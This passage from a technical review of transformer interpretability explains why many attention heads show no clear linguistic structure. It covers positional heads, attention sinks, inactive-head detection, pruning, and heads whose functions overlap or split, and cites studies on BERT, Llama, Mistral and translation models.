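If a model has to rebuild *preposterous* before it can relate the word to *plan*, the noun it describes, we might expect subword-merging heads to form before heads that follow grammatical relations, but the evidence is thin. In Wang and colleagues' small model, head 7 of the first layer helped complete words such as *Fitzgerald* and *transformation* at step 8,500, before it switched to handling brackets. But another first-layer head was already helping with *one year ago* at the same step, so neither kind of sequence clearly came first. Completing a word is also different from building a representation of it, and this model has no MLPs to do the second half of building one.

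*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compared heads in three layers of Pythia 1.4B with features predicted by a mathematical approximation of training. Heads in the middle layer, 13, became different from one another fastest, while layer 2 picked up the predicted features more slowly. Since the known subword-merging heads are mostly in the first few layers, this doesn't support the idea that those heads form first. But the comparison doesn't identify what any head does.

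Models that learn their own subwords change them gradually during training. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the subword boundaries shifted rapidly at first and then settled closer to morpheme boundaries, while Zonkey's moved away from word boundaries. These changes are in how the model divides words, so they don't show when attention heads learn to join the pieces.

A direct test would take fairly little computation. Kamoda and colleagues used only the weights of a trained GPT-2 to find heads that favour the pieces of words, so researchers could repeat the calculation on checkpoints saved during training. Aoyama and Wilcox saved 30 such checkpoints for their GPT-2 models. Researchers could score only pairs of tokens from the same word and plot the result next to the grammar score to see which rises first.

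## Why do many heads show no linguistic structure?

Many heads attend to tokens based on position, repetition or word frequency rather than on which word or phrase the tokens belong to. Others add almost nothing for most tokens, or matter only for kinds of text that researchers seldom test. Several heads may also perform one linguistic function together, so that none of them shows linguistic structure on its own. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same head, so researchers need tests that distinguish between them.

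### Heads that follow position

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues trained models with 48 encoder heads each to translate English into Russian, German and French. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was always the token just before or just after the current one. The largest weight averaged more than 0.8 in every positional head.

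These positional heads were also among the most important. Voita and colleagues estimated importance by working backwards from the model's top prediction and dividing the credit among components according to how much each contributed. Positional heads are common in other models too. In BERT, Clark and colleagues found four heads that gave more than half of their attention to the previous token on average, and five that gave more than half to the next one. In Llama 2-7B, almost all the previous-token heads that Ferrando and Voita identified were by far the most important heads in their layers, so a head can be important without following linguistic boundaries.

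*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows how such a head can work in a model with rotary encoding. The model is small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Part of the attention score between two tokens that are $\tau$ positions apart is

$$s_\tau=a^{\top}R_\tau\,b$$

where $a$ is a direction present in nearly every query, $b$ is a direction present in nearly every key, and $R_\tau$ is the rotation for that distance. Because $a$ and $b$ hardly depend on which tokens are involved, this part of the score depends almost entirely on distance. The model needed the query component at 96.7% of tokens and the key component at 99.8%, and their product was highest at short distances.

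Random tokens are a good test for positional heads because they contain no words or phrases. A positional head should still attend to the previous token, whereas a subword-merging head should mostly stop doing so. The study averaged each head's attention over random sequences and over ordinary text, and the same head stood out as the clearest previous-token head in both. On ordinary text, though, only about 60% of its attention went to the previous token, so it does other things as well.

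### Why heads use attention sinks

A head that links objects to their verbs has nothing to do at *By* or *of*, but its weights there must still sum to 1. Suppose that $n$ ordinary tokens all have a score of 0 and one other token, the sink, has a score of $s$. The softmax gives the sink a weight of

$$\alpha_{\text{sink}}=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n}$$

and the head's output is

$$o=\alpha_{\text{sink}}\,v_{\text{sink}}+(1-\alpha_{\text{sink}})\,\bar v$$

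where $\bar v$ is the average value of the ordinary tokens. Without a sink, the head would add $\bar v$, a blend of the whole text, to the residual stream whether or not it was useful. If the sink takes 99% of the weight and its own value is close to zero, only 1% of that blend remains. This requires a score of about 9.4 in a text of 128 tokens and 12.2 in a text of 2,048, so a sink needs only a slightly higher score in a much longer text.

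BERT uses the end-of-passage marker in this way. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to this marker. It appears twice in most of their 128-token texts, so it would get about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. At the marker itself, heads gave over 90% of their attention to the two markers, so they weren't collecting much from the passage. This counts against another explanation the researchers considered, that the marker collects information about the whole passage for other heads to read. They also calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's loss. From layer 5 onwards, the effect was very small for attention to the marker, as we would expect if attending to it is a way of adding nothing.

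Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks force a softmax model to have a sink. In the task, the model must output zero at every token except a special trigger, where it must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the first. The proof for a one-layer model works roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the model keeps a fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens at places where it must output zero.
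2. The values of those tokens must then be close to zero, or they would show up in the output.
3. A token's value doesn't depend on whether a trigger comes later. When the trigger arrives, the model therefore has almost nothing left to average, and it fails the task.

As the permitted error shrinks, the model therefore has to put nearly all its attention on the first token everywhere except at the trigger. Ran-Milo also showed that a model can solve the task without a sink if its softmax is replaced with a function that can set every weight to zero. The behaviour of small trained models matched the proof. The task resembles the behaviour of a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

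For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position, so it doesn't imply that language models need as many sinks as they have. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that sinks can be suppressed without making a model worse at predicting text.

The best test in a large model is to give heads another way to add nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a learned gate:

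$$o'=o\odot\sigma(xW)$$

Here $x$ is the current token's vector, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. With the gate, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, averaged over layers, and from 83% to 4% in one layer. This strongly supports the idea that ordinary heads reduce their output by attending to the first token.

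### Why the first token?

In a GPT-style model, the first token can attend only to itself, while every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that this makes the first token a natural anchor, because no other token changes its vector through attention.

Sun and colleagues found that in Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks, usually MLPs, write very large numbers into a few entries of the first token's vector. Each layer rescales its input to a standard length, so these few entries dominate and the rescaled vector is nearly the same in every text. Heads can then learn to attend to one fixed key. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key and value vectors are unusually short. The key still gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries, and the short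 value adds little to the output.

Other tokens can become sinks too. In Llama 2-7B, Ferrando and Voita found a distinct cluster of 826 punctuation marks, 823 of which were the first full stop in a text. Most layers barely changed the vectors of these full stops, and later tokens attended to them much as they did to the marker that opens the text. This happened even when the full stop was part of an abbreviation, as in *St. Thomas*. A head that attends to such a full stop may appear to mark the end of a sentence when it is using the token as a sink.

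### Is a head with a sink inactive?

Heavy attention to the first token is a poor sign that a head does nothing. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve ways of identifying inactive heads in 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. For each input, they zeroed the selected heads' outputs. They then measured how many heads they could remove while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, within 1% of the original.

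On average, 4.6% of heads could be removed when they were selected by their attention to the first token, and 12.2% when they were selected by the best of the other measures. That measure was usually the length of a head's output vector compared with those of other heads in its layer. The difference was largest in one of the fine-tuned OLMo 2 models, where the figures were 2.1% and 20.6%.

The 12.2% figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of eleven measures separately for each model. In three of the models, the best measure was first-token attention. MMLU also depends on a single answer token per question, so damage to a head that helps with ordinary prose might not lower the score. But the main point holds. A head's output can be tiny without a sink if all the value vectors it reads are short, and it can be substantial with a sink if the remaining attention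 falls on a long value vector.

Sun and colleagues found that attention sinks bias some heads towards short-range links that capture local sentence structure. A head that puts most of its attention on the first token could therefore still serve a linguistic function.

Some results don't fit the simple account of sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) gave each head an extra, learnable sink that corresponds to no token. In some heads it absorbed most of the unused attention, but in others the first token still received a lot. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis of models that process images and text, in which the sink carries information about the whole input and affects the output. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no softmax. Researchers can only reconstruct something like attention weights from how the model updates its memory,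 so its sink may have a different cause. Ran-Milo cites earlier work that found no sinks in Mamba models, so whether they have sinks is unsettled.

Researchers can distinguish an inactive head from a positional one by measuring the length of its output vector at each token. A positional head should produce some output at nearly every token, while a head that responds to a particular kind of token should produce much larger output when that kind of token appears.

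### Where attention goes in Mistral-7B

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, from November 2026, counted where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B send their attention. The texts were 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of all attention went to sinks, rising to 84% in layer 2. The rest divided as follows:

| Destination | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
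| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9–64 tokens back | 19.1% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting and matching brackets | 5.8% |
| Earlier copies of the current token, or tokens next to them | 5.9% |

Just over half of the non-sink attention stayed within 64 tokens, and this share hardly changed with depth. Distant content words were the most common main destination (490 heads), followed by the previous token (214 heads).

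Another test in the study spread the attention that a head gave to sinks evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the two layers reported, this did more harm than removing the head. The result supports the softmax argument, since a blend of irrelevant values was worse than no output.

The count is less informative about grammar because it sorts most links by distance. The 18.1% for links of 2–8 tokens could include a lot of linguistic structure or very little.

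### Repeated words, rare words and shared references

Some heads select tokens by their content but still don't follow words or phrases. In every translation model that Voita and colleagues examined in 2019, one first-layer head was much more important than the others in its layer, and it attended to the rarest tokens in the sentence. In the model trained on film subtitles, excluding sentences that contain only very common words, this head attended most to the rarest token in 66% of cases and to one of the two rarest in 83%. The subtitles averaged about eight tokens, so random choice would find one of the two rarest about a quarter of the time. Such a head would often attend to a piece of a name or unusual word, but it does so from tokens throughout the sentence, not just from the rest of that word.

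Heads also commonly group tokens by repetition. Halevi and colleagues found that when head 8 in BERT's last layer gave two tokens similar outputs, they were often copies of the same word, anywhere in the text. In the layer's other eleven heads, pairs with similar outputs were less than 50 tokens apart on average. Those heads also favoured pairs within the same sentence, which made up more than a third of the total.

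Halevi and colleagues take this as evidence of learning, because their 128-token texts contain three or four sentences. But two tokens chosen at random from three equal sentences would share a sentence about a third of the time, and nearby tokens would do so more often. A comparison with random pairs at the same distances would show whether sentence boundaries matter. The pattern could also arise more simply, because attention in this layer concentrates on full stops and commas, and tokens that attend to the same full stop will get similar outputs.

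In Mistral-7B, heads that find earlier copies of a word help the model predict text. The study selected 16 heads that read from an earlier occurrence of the current token, then tested a simple rule that predicts whatever followed the word these heads attend to. This rule matched the model's own predictions better than rules that chose the earlier occurrence without using attention. Researchers have named many other roles for heads, such as comparing numbers or retrieving information from a long text. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) lists several of them.

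A head can also be clearly linguistic and still fail every test for words and phrases. Clark and colleagues studied coreference, in which two expressions, such as *the minister* and *she*, refer to the same thing. For 65% of mentions, one BERT head attended most to an earlier mention of the same person or thing. Choosing the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest with the same main word was right 52% of the time, so repetition explains much of the head's success but not all of it. With pronouns, the head scored 64% and the same-word rule 47%.

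Researchers could test whether a head follows repetition or meaning by replacing the second copy of a word with a synonym. A head that matches identical tokens should then stop attending from the second word to the first. Researchers could also repeat a string of random tokens, where only a head that matches tokens should still attend to the earlier copy.

### Heads for other kinds of text

Many studies of grammar use newspaper or web text, so a head that deals with arithmetic or code may appear to do nothing. Ferrando and Voita measured the importance of every head in Llama 2-7B on web text, computer code, addition and subtraction problems, and sentences in four languages. Some of the heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on web text. The important heads also differed between addition, code and languages other than English.

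The split was finer for arithmetic than for languages. A few heads were active for addition but not subtraction, or the reverse, although most of the important heads served both. There were no separate heads for Russian, Italian or Spanish, only heads for non-English text.

Ferrando and Voita also used the weights alone to check which tokens these heads tend to promote. Heads active on code promoted tokens such as *return*, *function* and *Xcode*, and a head active on other languages promoted tokens from several of them. The specialisation is more convincing because the heads promote tokens that match the text they are active on, though the analysis didn't remove any heads.

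According to Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, earlier work on the same model found that removing one head had no effect on the model's loss on Wikipedia text, where the head was dormant. Ran-Milo reproduces that head's attention patterns, which vary on code but concentrate on the first token in Wikipedia-like text. A study of phrases in Wikipedia text would find no structure in this head, but it wouldn't show what the head does on other text.

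Testing a head on several kinds of text should include measuring its output as well as its attention. In an OLMo 2 model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the heads attending strongly to the first token were mostly in later layers on one multiple-choice test and mostly in early layers on another. When they identified inactive heads by the length of their output vectors, those heads were distributed similarly across layers on both tests. So a head's attention can change a lot between texts without much change in how active it is.

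The training text also affects how well heads track linguistic structure. In the translation models of Voita and colleagues, the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 45% of the time after training on a standard translation dataset, but 77% after training on subtitles. They suggest that this link matters more in subtitles because subtitles contain far more first- and second-person subjects.

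### Heads that a model can lose

A model may also have more heads than it needs. To find out how many a translation model can spare, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and continued training with a penalty for every gate likely to stay open:

$$L=L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_h P(g_h\neq 0)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from the English–Russian model lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. In the model trained on subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25. Heads with positional and grammatical functions tended to be removed last. When 17 heads were left, they still performed every identified function.

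In the same year, Michel, Levy and Neubig also found that translation models could work almost as well with some heads removed, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note.

The removed heads may have done useful work in the full model. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while they closed the gates, so the remaining heads could take over some of that work, and positional heads did begin to follow grammatical relations too. Several heads had followed the same relation in the full model, so some of the removed heads may have been grammatical heads that duplicated others.

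The spare heads may also have been useful earlier in training. Voita and colleagues pruned heads throughout the model, including the decoder, then trained new models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer:

| Heads left, of 144 | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 29.60 | – |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
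| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

With 36 heads, the pruned model lost 0.54 BLEU and the new model lost 1.04. Voita and colleagues conclude that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues didn't retrain their models, and on average they could remove only about 12% of heads, compared with 79% of the encoder heads in the English–Russian model. The models and tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but retraining probably accounts for part of the gap.

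Removing heads one at a time and then together, without retraining the model, would distinguish redundant heads from inactive ones. Removing them together should do much more harm than expected from the individual removals only if the heads are redundant.

### Behaviours that extend across heads

Interpretability researchers usually study heads because the model's design separates them, but training doesn't have to give each head one job. Suppose that at *erous*, each of five heads puts 0.2 of its attention on *prep*. If all five transform *prep* into the same vector, together they contribute as much of it as one head with a weight of 1. Yet each would fail a test that requires a head to take more than half of its influence from the same word. In Llama 2-7B, three heads act jointly on split words, which is a milder case of this problem.

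*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits each weight matrix into a sum of components and treats these, rather than heads, as the basic units. Each component reads one direction and writes one direction. Training favours components that the model needs on as few tokens as possible. The model's output should also stay almost the same when the researchers remove the components it doesn't need, even in the most damaging combination.

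In one layer of the small model, the pair of components behind previous-token attention extends across several heads. The researchers compared the information that each head reads from the tokens it attends to, and found about as much overlap as they would expect between random matrices, so the heads don't seem to be redundant. A model may instead use several heads with the same attention pattern because each can carry only part of a token's vector, although the researchers consider the evidence for this weak.

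Most heads in the layer also attend to punctuation and line breaks, as described earlier. The key component behind this attention is necessary at 16% of tokens, including brackets and some common words such as *the* and *and*. The heads differ in range. For example, one attends to boundaries many tokens back, and two others attend to boundaries only a few tokens back. The researchers suggest that information about these boundaries helps the model close brackets or continue a list. Scoring the heads separately would not reveal that they share a mechanism.

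The opposite problem is that one head can have several jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small (2019). A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers try to give each entry a meaning. The study looked at the ten entries most strongly associated with each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

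The study confirmed one case without the autoencoder. It built a separate test set for each of two tasks it had attributed to head 2 of layer 10, then removed each head in that layer in turn. Removing head 2 raised the loss most on both tasks. The 90% figure is less certain because it depends on what counts as related. Completing dates and completing prices could count as two tasks or as a single task of completing numbers. The study acknowledges that it may have missed patterns at some levels of abstraction.

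If a head has several jobs, its score on any one of them can be low even when it does that job well. Researchers could test this by scoring the head only on the tokens where a particular component or dictionary entry is active. To test whether several heads share a job, they could remove one component from all the heads at once and compare the damage with that from removing each head alone. Both tests depend on the decomposition being right, and so far researchers have tried parameter decomposition on a much smaller model than the ones in common use.

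### When the labels or the measure are wrong

One possible explanation is that heads do group tokens sensibly, but researchers have compared them with the wrong labels. As we saw, BERT's possessive head links *'s* to the possessed noun, while the annotators link the possessor to that noun. Linguists also disagree about which words to link. In *the preposterous plan of 1848*, the annotation scheme that Clark and colleagues used links *1848* to *of*, and *of* to *plan*. Universal Dependencies, another widely used scheme, links *1848* directly to *plan*, so a head that does the same would be counted as correct under that scheme but wrong under the one Clark and colleagues used.

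Labels can also be too broad. One query component in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* responds to linking verbs such as *is* and *seems*, but it matters mostly when the verb follows *it* or *there*, as in *it is unusual* and *there was a problem*. Linguists recognise these constructions, but a standard test would group *it is unusual* with every other subject-verb pair. If such sentences made up 5% of that category, a head that handled them perfectly and did nothing else would score 5%.

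Whether a head counts as syntactic also depends on the measure. Voita and colleagues called a head syntactic if its accuracy was at least 10% higher than that of always choosing the most common relative position. In their English–Russian models, the best heads for linking adjectives to nouns scored 82% with the standard training dataset and 81% with subtitles. The positional baselines were 72% and 80%, so only the first head qualified, although the two were almost equally accurate. The second head may have learned the same relation, but this is hard to detect in the subtitles because adjectives there were usually in the expected position. Sentences with other words between the adjective and the noun would test this more fairly.

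This reply is reasonable for particular heads, but it can't account for every null result. With enough labels and measures, a researcher could find a match for almost any head, including one with random weights. A new label is convincing only if it predicts something the researcher didn't use to choose it, such as which words the head will link in new sentences or which of the model's predictions will get worse when the head is removed.
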